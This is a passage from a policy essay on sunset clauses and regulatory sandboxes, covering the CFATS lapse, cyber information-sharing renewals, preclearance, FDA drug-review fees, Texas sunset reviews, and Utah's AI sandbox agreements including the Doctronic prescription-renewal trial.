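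Congress had extended the program four times with bipartisan support, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. In 2023 the House passed another two-year extension by 409 votes to 1. The Senate can approve a bill within minutes if no member objects, but Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported. Senators could still have passed the bill through the slower process, which takes up debating time. They spent their last day before the summer break on the annual defense bill instead, and the program expired on July 28.

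The program was less secure than its long record of renewals made it seem. Even if each extension had a 90 percent chance of passing, five in a row would have only about a 59 percent chance.

The industry objected at once. In Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*, a spokesperson for the American Chemistry Council, a trade group, said the program was "certainly not the type of program that you want to see expire". Although companies could build their own fences, they needed the government to check their workers against its terrorist watchlist. The program was screening about 500,000 people when it lapsed.

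Over the life of the program, the screening found 13 people on the watchlist. It cost the government about $500,000 a year for some eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. It is unclear from this figure whether the checks were worthwhile, because a watchlist match is not proof of a plot, and the checks may also have discouraged some dangerous people from applying for jobs.

Inspectors stopped work on the program within days. Four months later, Murray, a senior official at the agency that ran CFATS, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country had no regulatory program for chemical security for the first time in 15 years. The agency expanded ChemLock, a voluntary service that offered free security assessments and training. It then cut back most of the on-site assessments after its chemical security staff fell from 214 in 2024 to 52 in 2025. Those job losses were part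 of wider cuts, so the lapse did not cause them directly, but a voluntary service is easier to shrink than one required by law.

Three years after the lapse, the agency had not assessed its effects. When GAO tried to examine the old inspection records, it found that officials no longer kept them in a reliable form. The lapse therefore ended the collection of new evidence and made the old evidence harder to use. In August 2026, the department also rejected GAO's recommendation to offer voluntary watchlist checks, citing the loss of its legal framework.

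Industry groups have supported attempts to bring CFATS back, including a defense bill amendment described by the trade publication 3E. The program was still not in force as of September 2026. Each plant now decides how much security it needs, and a careful company can lose business to one that spends less on it.

### Sharing warnings about cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also had the support of the companies it affected. Participation is voluntary, and the law's protection against antitrust and some other lawsuits extends to warnings that companies send to the government. The original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, before Congress had renewed the law.

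Since then Congress has renewed the law for short periods. A funding bill restored it on November 12, 2025, and extended it to January 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. President Trump signed the next extension on February 3, four days after that deadline. It ran to September 30 and applied retroactively to the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. DiMolfetta (2026) reported a further extension to December 11 in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

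Retroactive protection helped companies that had shared warnings during a gap, but they could not count on it at the time. Cybersecurity Dive suggested that companies which had stopped sharing might not resume for a two-month extension. The visible damage seems modest so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat information, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that there had not been "too much change", although the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers.

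Congress had favorable reviews of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In July 2025, GAO found that federal agencies' work under the law had helped companies and government share information, according to Bright Defense's *CISA 2015 Faces September 30 Expiration*. Recent inspector general reviews had found no illegal sharing of personal data, the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) reports. The same paper lists ways to modernize the law, which does not mention AI or explicitly cover the control systems of pipelines and power plants.

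A dispute over a separate issue has blocked a longer renewal. Rand Paul, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the law, wanted any long extension to include an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The Trump administration asked for a straightforward extension, and a House committee unanimously approved a ten-year one, but the law's backers still had no way to bypass Paul.

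In November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law in the annual defense bill. They argued that AI systems could now exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders needed to share warnings faster. The House version included the renewal, but the Senate version did not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Congress could also pass a long renewal through the draft Great American AI Act.

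The repeated deadlines have not produced a better law. The February extension changed only the date, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, and by October Congress still had not updated the definitions. Daniel asked for a medium-term renewal without changes so that lawmakers would have time to write the AI provisions properly. He wanted the law to cover "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a copy of an AI model on the original's answers. For this law, a later expiry date might well lead to a better review than another early one.

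### Preclearance, renewed on an old formula

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required places with a history of racial discrimination in voting to get approval before changing their election rules. This approval, called preclearance, came from the US attorney general or a federal court in Washington. A county that wanted to move a polling station had to show that the change would not discriminate, and had to wait for approval before making it. The requirement was originally due to expire after five years.

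Congress renewed preclearance in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006, even though the states and counties it covered stood to gain from a lapse. The last renewal was for 25 years and passed the House 390 to 33 and the Senate 98 to 0. By the usual signs of a useful review, it was one of the most thorough renewals of any temporary law. Before voting, Congress held long hearings and collected thousands of pages of evidence, including many examples of recent discrimination.

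But Congress did not update the formula that decided which places needed preclearance. The formula still relied on past voting tests and on registration and turnout in the elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. To write a new one, members would have had to name the places that still deserved special supervision, which could have split the large majority for renewal.

In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the Voting Rights Act formula that determined which places needed federal approval, called preclearance, before changing their voting rules, ruling that it no longer reflected current conditions. The preclearance requirement remained law, but without a formula it applied almost nowhere. Congress could write a new formula but has not. People who objected to a new voting rule in the places previously covered then had to sue, often after the rule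 had taken effect.

The deadline made Congress gather evidence about discrimination but did not make it use that evidence to decide where the rule should apply. An AI law could have a similar problem if lawmakers kept renewing a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model long after smaller models had become equally dangerous. A court might not strike down such a threshold, since *Shelby County* relied on the principle that states should be treated equally, but the law would still miss those smaller models.

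### Drug-review fees, renewed every five years

Companies cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. That requirement is permanent, but the law that provides much of the money for the reviews expires every five years. Since 1992 it has let the FDA collect fees from companies to hire more reviewers. Congress has renewed the law six times, most recently in 2022, and the current term ends in September 2027.

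If the fees lapsed, the FDA would have to lay off reviewers once its reserves ran out. Applications would pile up, companies with finished drugs would lose sales while they waited, and patients could wait longer for treatments. Companies, patient groups and the agency therefore all have reasons to want the fees renewed on time, even though they disagree about the terms.

Each round also includes a review, in which the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, consults patients and other members of the public, and sends its proposals to Congress. The first round aimed for decisions on 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months, and the second gradually shortened the target to ten months. Both sides can use figures from the previous five years to argue about whether the last targets were realistic.

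The deadline can help safety as well as speed. In 2007, three years after the painkiller Vioxx was withdrawn over heart risks, the renewal law also gave the FDA power to order companies to study the risks of drugs already on sale. In 2022, however, Congress ran short of time and left most proposed policy changes out of the renewal.

This arrangement gives the industry considerable influence over its regulator. Companies negotiate the goals of a program that depends on their money, and their most obvious interest is in quick decisions. But their influence is limited, because a company unhappy with the terms still needs the FDA's approval to sell its drug.

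### Who has to want the renewal

Theory suggests that protections lapse when only the regulated parties gain from delay. For each case, the table shows who benefited from inaction, who could block a renewal, and what Congress or the California legislature knew when the expiry date came.

| Law | Who gained if nobody acted | Who could block renewal | Evidence at the deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
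| Assault weapons ban | Gun makers and buyers | Either house or the president | Government-funded study with mixed results | No federal ban; some state bans |
| Body-camera ban | Police and technology sellers | Either house or the governor | No required evaluation | No statewide ban when it ended; local bans |
| CFATS | Few companies; most wanted renewal | One senator, when time was short | Inspection records | A voluntary service, later cut back |
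| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Opponents seeking a concession | A Senate committee chair | Favorable official reviews | Short extensions |
| Preclearance | Covered states and counties | Either house or the president | Extensive hearings | Renewal, then the formula struck down |
| Drug-review fees | Almost nobody | Either house or the president | Results from the last five years | Regular renewal with new goals |

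The assault weapons and body-camera bans fit the claim well. CFATS and the information-sharing law are exceptions, because both lapsed even though the affected companies wanted to keep them. Preclearance is also an exception, because Congress renewed it four times against the interests of the places it restricted.

Whether Congress renews an expiring law seems to depend more on how much harm a lapse would do, and how soon, than on whether industry supports the law. Industry supported both CFATS and the cyber-warning law, but neither lapse stopped anyone's business. Chemical plants could keep operating, and most companies that already shared cyber warnings kept doing so. A lapse in drug-review fees, by contrast, would delay products worth billions of dollars. Preclearance was protected differently, because civil rights groups and voters would have noticed its loss and many members of Congress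 did not want to be seen opposing it. This explanation comes from the same six cases, so it may not hold for other laws.

An AI testing duty that expired would work more like the assault weapons ban than the drug fees, since developers could release their next model without the test. Lawmakers could imitate the drug-fee system by permanently requiring government approval before release and letting only the review fees expire. Developers would then need Congress to renew the fees so that their models were approved on time. They would also have good reason to lobby against the approval requirement itself, which Congress could still repeal.

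## Studies of programmes that make rules expire or come up for review

Programs that set expiry dates for many agencies or rules offer broader evidence than individual laws, because researchers can count how many the government reviewed, changed, closed or renewed unchanged. Most of the counts come from American states, whose programs mainly cover agencies and licensing boards rather than individual safety rules. The two are closely linked, though, since a state that closes its medical board may have nobody left to enforce its rules on doctors.

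### How Texas reviews its agencies

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 agencies and other public bodies that come up for review over 12 years, an average of 22 every two years. The commission has ten legislators and two members of the public, and its staff do most of the research.

Each review starts with the agency's report on its own work, including performance data and any problems it has noticed. Staff then collect public comments, which they do not share with the agency, so a company or a patient can criticize it freely. They publish their findings, the commission holds a public hearing, and its members vote on what to propose. Finally, the legislature considers a bill, which it can rewrite like any other. If the bill passes, the agency usually continues for another 12 years. If no bill passes, most agencies have up to a year to close.

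Staff begin by asking whether Texas still needs the agency. They also ask whether it could impose fewer burdens and still protect the public, how it handles complaints, and whether another agency does the same work. They now also ask about any AI systems the agency uses and how it oversees them.

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The reviews led the legislature to abolish 42 agencies and programs outright, and to close another 54 and merge them or move their work elsewhere. About 7 percent of reviews therefore ended in outright abolition, or 16 percent including mergers and transfers.

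The reviews have had more effect on the agencies that survived. Since 2001, about 80 percent of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law. In two recent legislative sessions, the process ended 68 kinds of license, registration and permit in low-risk fields such as guard dog training. The reviews can also strengthen protection. When reviewers found that the four boards overseeing psychologists, social workers and other therapists had a backlog of complaints to investigate, the legislature put them under one new agency.

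The commission credits its work with $1.1 billion in savings and added revenue, or $17 for every dollar the state has spent on it since 1985. These figures depend partly on forecasts by the commission's own staff. In 2025 the staff estimated that one change to prisoners' rehabilitation programs would save more than $147 million over five years, which was more than the net savings from the whole two-year round of reviews, about $135 million. The savings are also a poor measure of safety, since a cheaper inspection agency may find fewer hazards.

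Nine of the 12 bodies reviewed in the 2024–25 round would have continued whatever the legislature did, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025). Of the other three, the prison system and the state's information technology department survived, but the Texas Lottery Commission did not. Reviewers had found it passive and without a clear direction, and the Sunset commission had ordered a second review of its leadership. The legislature gave the Lottery Commission's work to the state's licensing department, banned lottery ticket courier services and scheduled another review of the lottery for 2028–29. This is close to what supporters of sunset clauses hope for, because lawmakers had evidence of a problem and changed both the regulator and the rules.

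The Texas Medical Board nearly closed in 2017 because of a dispute over a bill that had little to do with medicine. Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor, wanted the legislature to pass a "bathroom bill" restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. He threatened to hold up agency renewals to force a special session, and the regular session ended without them. The Texas Tribune (2017) quoted a warning that, without the board, anyone could call themselves a doctor and nobody could challenge the claim. The governor called the special session, and in August the House voted unanimously to renew the board and other agencies (Associated Press, 2017). The unanimous vote suggests that few people had doubted the need for a medical board. The legislature had also needed a special session in 2009, after it failed to renew several agencies, including the transportation department.

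Bills that must pass are useful to others besides politicians with unrelated demands. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that interest groups have used them to expand government, and wants the state to remove the "must pass" feature. That would make the bills less useful for bargaining, but also remove much of the pressure on lawmakers to act on a review.

### Closures in the other states

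*Sunset* (Kearney, 1990) reports a survey, conducted in 1988 and 1989, of the 36 states that had adopted sunset laws. It found that the laws had closed some agencies but, more importantly, had led to many changes in how the surviving agencies worked. By then 12 states had stopped using the process. They complained that reviews took too much time and money, interest groups lobbied hard, few citizens took part, and fewer agencies closed than expected.

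Daniels, in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, reports 271 closures by 1982 and 325 by January 1989, so more than four-fifths happened in the first six years. The first reviews probably removed bodies that had little left to do, leaving later reviewers fewer easy targets. Closures alone also don't show whether government shrank. Florida closed 90 agencies under its sunset law but created 104 new ones over the same period.

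The states that adopted these laws were often poorly equipped to carry them out. An early study that Daniels describes found that states with less professional legislatures were more likely to adopt them. Daniels interprets sunset laws as a way for a weak legislature to gain some control over state agencies. But part-time legislators with few staff struggle to evaluate dozens of agencies, and Kearney found that nearly all the states that gave up sunset review had weak legislatures of this kind. South Carolina ended its program in 1998 after concluding that the reviews cost far more than they brought in, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006).

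Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, collected more recent results from 11 states, mostly from between 2005 and 2014.

| State | Reviews | Boards or laws ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Maryland | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Nevada | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| Oklahoma | 21 | 2 | 10% |
| Washington | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Hawaii | 1 | 1 | 100% |
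| Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware | 48 | 0 | 0% |
| All 11 states | 505 | 104 | 21% |

Ohio accounts for most of the closures because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share falls to about 11 percent. Some of the closures also didn't end regulation. In 2002 reviewers in Maryland recommended that the state continue to regulate electrolysis, a method of hair removal, although too few people held licenses to support a separate board. Maryland closed the board and set up a committee under its nursing board to do the same job.

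A renewal can still bring changes. Baugus and Bose looked at 15 reviews, of which seven ended in renewal with significant changes or recommendations, five in renewal without them, two in abolition and one in a postponed decision. The sample was small and not chosen scientifically, but the pattern matches Kearney's finding that sunset reviews change more agencies than they close.

### What the statistical studies can show

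The number of closures is not enough to tell what would have happened without a sunset law. Sobel and Dove (2012), in *State Regulatory Review*, tried to answer this by comparing all 50 states. They measured regulation in six ways, including spending on enforcement, a *Forbes* ranking and, for 28 states, the number of new rules per resident. They used regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate influence of several factors, to compare 15 state procedures for controlling regulation.

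States with sunset provisions had less regulation on all six measures. The link was statistically significant for only three of the six when Sobel and Dove used totals instead of figures per resident for most of the measures and adjusted for each state's population.

The main difficulty is that states choose whether to adopt sunset laws. Sobel and Dove consider the possibility that heavily regulated states adopt them as a remedy. They correctly point out that this would make sunset laws appear to go with more regulation, whereas they found the opposite. But a legislature that dislikes regulation might both pass a sunset law and approve fewer rules, which would make the law look effective even if it did nothing. Sobel and Dove partly account for political differences by including each state's vote in the 2008 presidential election, but many of the sunset laws were about 30 years old by then.

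In Tennessee, new rules expire after a year unless the legislature extends them, yet from 2005 through 2010 lawmakers let only one expire, according to earlier research that Sobel and Dove cite. The deadline could still reduce regulation if agencies wrote fewer or better rules because they expected lawmakers to read them. But agencies have little reason to worry about that review if lawmakers extend nearly every rule each year.

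Quandt and a co-author, Tanner Jones, looked at changes over time instead. They used about 60 years of data to compare states that adopted sunset laws with states that had not, before and after adoption. They found that adoption went with an average rise of 27 percent in economic output per person within ten years. It is very hard to believe that reviewing agencies could have such a large effect. An economy growing at 2 percent a year needs about 12 years to grow that much. The estimate also shrank considerably when the researchers left out states without a good match.

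The gains that Quandt and Jones found tapered off after about five years, which fits the early burst of closures in Daniels's figures. Quandt suggests that the first reviews clear a backlog and that agencies then learn how to survive them. If so, the first review of an AI safety law might find outdated tests or duplicate reports, but later reviews would need new evidence to be worth the effort.

*New Research*, from the Cicero Institute, where Quandt works, calls Tennessee the clearest success for laws that make individual rules expire. It estimates that Tennessee gained about $3,000 per person relative to a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it. But the legislature renewed nearly every rule in the years that Sobel and Dove describe, so something other than the expiry law may explain much of that gain.

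Both statistical studies also measure outcomes only indirectly related to safety. Sobel and Dove measure the amount of regulation, and Quandt and Jones measure economic output. A state that dropped a useless license and a state that dropped an effective inspection rule could look equally successful on either measure. Neither study examines whether injuries increased after a rule ended.

### Expiry dates for federal rules

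In 2021 the US Department of Health and Human Services finalized a regulation under which most of its rules would expire unless it reviewed them in time. In *A Sensible Sunset Review Process for Kansas*, Broughel says he contributed research to the department's economic analysis of the plan. After the administration changed, *The Biden Administration Should Not Sunset the Sunset Rule*, published in The Regulatory Review, argued that repealing the regulation would burden small businesses and violate the law. The department withdrew the regulation anyway, so there is no record of how many rules officials would have reviewed in time.

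In April 2025 President Trump ordered several agencies, including the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to add expiry dates to many of their energy regulations. Existing rules would end after one year unless the agency extended them, and the agency first had to ask the public about each rule's costs and benefits. Unlike the state programs, this plan did not require a legislative vote. The same agency would choose the rules, consider the comments and decide whether to extend them.

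The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied the order cautiously. In *The Sunset Rule* (2025), the commission explains that it left out the vast majority of its regulations, many because it considered them necessary to protect the public and others because they belonged to its licensing system, which the order exempted. Most of the rules it chose had little remaining use. Nobody had used one set of hearing procedures since the 1970s, and nobody had ever used two others. These rules will expire on January 8, 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026).

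A more controversial rule requires an assessment of how a new reactor would hold up if someone deliberately flew a large aircraft into it. When the NRC adopted the rule, it calculated the costs but did not quantify the benefits. The main benefit it identified was an "improvement in knowledge." In December 2025 the NRC concluded that the small gain in safety no longer justified the cost, partly because other regulations dealt with extreme events, though one of the two it named was still only a proposal. It also argued that operating plants would be no less safe, because their licenses already reflected the assessments.

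After critics objected, the NRC dropped the expiry date for the aircraft rule in January 2026. It responded to their comments and restored an expiry date in April. Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026) reports that the rule will now end on April 8, 2027, unless the agency extends it. The objections kept the rule in force for three more months and led to another chance to comment. An AI testing rule could be at a similar disadvantage, because companies can count what a test costs, while its main benefit may be knowledge about a disaster that has not happened.

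In May 2026, the Department of Energy announced expiry dates for 21 sets of regulations, including rules on research misconduct and the protection of contractors' employees. It expected little opposition. One commenter objected that the rules would expire even if the department never held the comment periods it had promised. The department withdrew the plan in July, but an identical proposal remained open, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*.

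The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power and gas markets, selected 53 regulations for its sunset rule, according to RTO Insider's *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* (2025). It rescinded one provision of the rule after an objection, and the rest took effect on December 5, 2025. Under the order's one-year limit, the first expiry dates would fall in early December 2026.

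At all three agencies, public objections changed the plan before any rule expired. Much of the useful review also came early, when officials decided which rules to include. An expiry date on a hearing procedure that nobody uses does little more than repeal it slowly, but an expiry date on a rule that still protects people lets an agency remove the protection by doing nothing.

### Whether the reviews take place

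Supporters often prefer a sunset clause to a review clause because they expect officials to ignore a review that has no consequences. The Texas results suggest that a schedule and a permanent staff can be enough to get reviews done. In the 2024–25 round, staff reviewed the nine bodies that could not expire as well as the three that could.

The threat of expiry mattered more once the reviews were finished. The Texas Ethics Commission could not expire, so when the legislature failed to pass the bill on it, nothing changed, and the agency will continue under its existing law until its next review in 12 years. The Lottery Commission's renewal bill also failed, but lawmakers had to decide what to do with the lottery because the commission was due to expire. This contrast is only suggestive, because the legislature also passed bills on four river authorities that could not expire.

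Sobel and Dove's broader comparison includes states that require periodic reviews of rules without making the rules expire. This requirement was associated with less regulation on one of the six main measures when agencies reviewed their own rules, and on none when someone else reviewed them. Earlier studies they cite found that most review requirements were ineffective or unenforced. These findings support the view that review clauses alone are weak, but a careful review that found every rule worth keeping would also leave the amount of regulation unchanged.

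A sunset clause can force a vote without producing a review. Tennessee's legislature can extend a year's worth of rules in a single law, which takes much less work than reviewing each one. The risk grows with the number of rules that expire together. Baugus and Bose estimate that a review takes several hundred to several thousand hours, depending on the board. Suppose a regulator has 40,000 staff hours a year for reviews, and a proper review of a safety rule takes 1,000. It can review 40 rules properly in a year. If 400 expire in the same year, it can spend only 100 hours on each, and officials will probably extend most of them unread or let some lapse by mistake. Alabama had this problem early on, when its legislature took on more agency reviews than it could do seriously.

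Texas avoids this by spreading its reviews over 12 years. Reviewing only the rules with the largest economic effects would also limit the work. In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposes that inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, check the costs and benefits of such rules after they take effect. He would begin with a pilot study to find out whether the reviews are worth doing. Someone also needs enough time to study what lawmakers have learned, since Gersen's case for temporary laws depends on lawmakers learning more over time.

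An AI safety law could follow the Texas model and set different expiry dates for its testing, reporting and audit duties. Reviewers would then give each duty more attention, but the public would probably give it less, and opponents could attack the duties one at a time. Separate dates would also lose the leverage that comes from having a duty expire together with a limit on state laws. A common date would keep that leverage, but the legislature would need to finish most of the reviews well before the deadline.

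## Evidence from regulatory sandboxes and trials

A legislature deciding whether to keep a safety rule rarely knows what would happen without it. California had this problem with its ban on face recognition in police body cameras. A regulatory sandbox could supply some of the missing evidence, since it lets a few companies work under altered rules while a regulator watches. But the regulator has to measure harm as well as commercial success, and someone has to use the results to decide whether to keep or change the rule.

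Regulatory sandboxes began in finance, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the idea to Mark Walport, the British government's chief scientific adviser, who took clinical trials of new drugs as the model. By the early 2020s more than 70 jurisdictions had a sandbox, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025). Sandboxes only partly resemble drug trials, because a good drug trial compares patients who get the drug with similar patients who don't, while a sandbox can run without any comparison group.

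### How a company enters and leaves

Utah's AI sandbox relaxes rules, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes each step of getting that relief for healthcare products. The entry requirements seem easy to meet, since a company must only use AI, have customers or intended customers in Utah, and show that relief from a rule would help it.

The company first sends a proposal of two to ten pages. If the office is interested, the company writes a second proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more, covering what the product does, what could go wrong and how the company would respond. Outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience assess this second proposal. The office then tests the product for ways to make it fail and negotiates a contract with the company.

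The contract can suspend a requirement, cap the fines for breaking it, or give the company time, such as 30 days, to fix a violation before any penalty. It can also protect a company that follows standards it has negotiated with the state. How much protection the public loses varies a good deal, because a cap on fines leaves the duty in force while a suspension removes it.

Once the product is in use, the company reports monthly on the product's performance and any harm to users. Every three months it should also tell the public how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI, compared with how often they disagreed with each other. By the end of the eleventh month it submits an annual report, in which it can ask for more time, a change in the law, or both.

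The ordinary rule applies again when the sandbox contract ends, unless the company gets an extension. An extension is easier to get than a new law because it does not need a legislative vote. A sandbox can therefore turn into a series of exemptions, even if everyone running it wants to learn from it.

### Sandboxes that help companies comply

The European Union's AI Act instead uses "sandbox" to mean supervised testing. A company developing a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, agrees on a plan with a national authority, which explains what the law requires and where the system falls short. At the end, the company receives an exit report that it can show to auditors.

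Buscemi and colleagues break the sandbox process into 29 activities, from preparing an application to monitoring the system after exit. They also distinguish sandboxes that offer only legal guidance from ones that add technical tests of accuracy, bias and security. A regulator could run the first kind alone but would need technical experts for the second.

Researchers disagree about whether EU authorities can relax any rules in a sandbox. Ahern writes that they cannot, and expects this to put some companies off. Buscemi and colleagues write that authorities may grant temporary exceptions where fundamental rights are not at risk, for example by letting a company phase in its documentation or record-keeping. Even if Buscemi and colleagues are right, the exceptions are small. Such a sandbox is unlikely to erode a protection, but it also cannot show what would happen if the protection were gone.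 It is better suited to testing whether a rule is clear and how much work it takes to follow.

The AI Act as first passed gave each of the 27 member states until August 2, 2026, to set up at least one sandbox. In 2024, 19 of them had a sandbox for financial technology, which gave them some experience to draw on. But a financial regulator supervises one industry, while an AI authority may have to advise on both medical software and university admissions. It also has to judge risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Ahern surveyed the preparations in June 2025 and concluded that member states had moved early but faced serious problems finding enough expertise and coordinating with each other.

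Coordination matters because each authority will interpret the same law. If one country accepts a brief check by a manager as "human oversight" and another requires the manager to be able to explain every decision, companies have a reason to apply to the first. Ahern calls this "sandbox arbitrage" and wants the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, to issue common guidance.

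Companies may also decide that a sandbox is not worth the trouble. Participation is voluntary, applicants may worry about revealing trade secrets, and completing a sandbox does not give them a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that a product meets the Act's requirements. They could get that presumption by following official technical standards, once these exist.

Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) report in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that the standards were still missing that year. The EU had also just adopted the Digital Omnibus, which delays many of the Act's duties and makes numerous changes to the sandbox provisions. Authorities were setting up sandboxes while legislators rewrote the rules for running them and standards bodies worked out what companies had to do.

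Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that some of this uncertainty is useful. Nobody knows exactly what a phrase like "human oversight" requires of software until developers and regulators try to turn it into a test, and fixing the answer too early would cut that work short. In their account, the law pushes developers to change their practices, and the developers produce evidence in the process. National authorities and standards bodies then gather the evidence and pass it to the Commission, which can adapt the rules.

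There is little evidence yet from working AI sandboxes to test this theory of how learning should happen, but it does suggest that learning is likely to fail when results have to be combined. One company's experience is too little to justify changing a law for a whole continent, so someone has to combine many results. If one country records how often managers overrule a hiring program and another records only whether the company finished its paperwork, there will be little to combine.

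### What studies of financial sandboxes measure

After a decade of financial sandboxes, there is still little research on whether they work. Ahern cites studies, including one by Cornelli and colleagues, that link opening a sandbox to more venture capital investment in financial technology. One plausible reason is that investors worry less about a new product when a regulator has already looked at it.

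More investment is a benefit but weak evidence about safety. A lending app could attract investors because it charges confused customers high fees. Regulators also choose which companies to admit, and those companies may have been more likely to raise money anyway. To learn about harm, researchers would have to compare complaints and losses among customers of sandbox companies with those among customers of similar companies outside the sandbox. They would also have to track both groups for years after the trial, since a loan or investment can take that long to go wrong.

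Ahern reports World Bank findings that the evidence on competition is mixed. Sandboxes take a lot of staff time and directly help only the companies they admit. A regulator can answer questions from any company without suspending a rule, and this may help far more companies than a sandbox does.

### Utah's relief agreements

Utah's legislature created its AI office in 2024 and let it negotiate "regulatory mitigation agreements", which are conditional waivers. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency responsible for the rule has to sign each one. Under the proposed SANDBOX Act, the White House could grant a waiver without an agency's approval if the agency missed its deadline.

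An agreement with Utah's AI policy office lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, for a maximum of three years. The office can end it at any time and for any reason. Only the legislature or the relevant agency can change the underlying rule, but the office must send legislators its findings and any recommended laws by November 30 each year. This gives lawmakers a regular way to use the results, which many sunset clauses lack.

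Utah's first regulatory mitigation agreement, in December 2024, was with ElizaChat, whose mental health app would reach students in participating school districts in stages. The law reserves therapy for licensed professionals, and an app could accidentally provide it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence regulatory mitigation agreement with ElizaChat*, the agreement gave the company 30 days to correct such a lapse and required it to alert trusted adults to severe cases. A second agreement, with Dentacor, covered help with diagnosing certain dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

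In 2025 Utah passed a general law on mental health chatbots, which limits what they may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. The office supported the law and points out that it gave companies a clear way to offer such tools. A sandbox should lead to general rules like this one, but the ElizaChat trial's results may have had little to do with the law, because the trial had started only shortly before and the office does not mention it when describing the law.

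### The Doctronic trial

Utah's best-documented agreement lets an AI system made by Doctronic renew prescriptions. The text is public as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025, and the service went live around the start of 2026. The 12-month first term began at signing, so it allowed only about nine months of actual use.

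Suppose a patient in rural Utah is about to run out of blood pressure tablets. The patient proves their identity online and uploads a photograph of the bottle, and an AI system checks a national prescription database for any later change in the dose. The patient then answers questions about how well the drug is working, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health problems. If nothing looks wrong, the system can approve another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. If the answers conflict or the case is complicated, it refers the patient to a doctor.

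The system cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. The original list still covered about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners.

There is a serious case for trying this. According to Doctronic's application, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas, and doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. Someone who stops taking a heart drug because no appointment was available is also harmed, and the ordinary licensing rule may contribute.

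The legal relief combines a permission with a promise not to enforce. Utah's licensing division agrees not to act against Doctronic for otherwise unlawful conduct as long as the company keeps to the agreement, but injured patients can still sue.

The division similarly promises not to discipline doctors merely for acting as the named prescriber for AI renewals, even if they never deal with the patient. A patient could still sue such a doctor for malpractice, but the promise is in tension with the office's assurance that a licensed doctor stands behind every prescription and that the licensing standards for those doctors are "untouched".

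A state cannot waive federal law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signaled it will not intervene. Doctronic therefore seems to be relying on federal nonenforcement, which a later administration could reverse.

The trial reduces human supervision in stages. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the AI's decision takes effect immediately and a doctor reviews it afterward. In the third, doctors check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Utah has used the same approach for later pilots, though with different numbers.

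| Pilot | Task | Doctor approves first | Agreement needed to move on | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewing about 190 drugs | First 250 patients; later changed to 250 prescriptions in each drug group | No figure in the published agreement | Review afterward for 1,000 patients |
| Legion Health | Renewing psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | More than 98% | Review afterward for 1,000 requests, with a 99% target |
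| Nolla Health | First prescriptions for acne | First 100 patients | At least 95%, with no missed safety stops | Review afterward for 500 patients |

Staged supervision resembles the moving limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. That limit should follow the regulator's beliefs rather than the developer's, so it matters who produces the data.

### What the first results show

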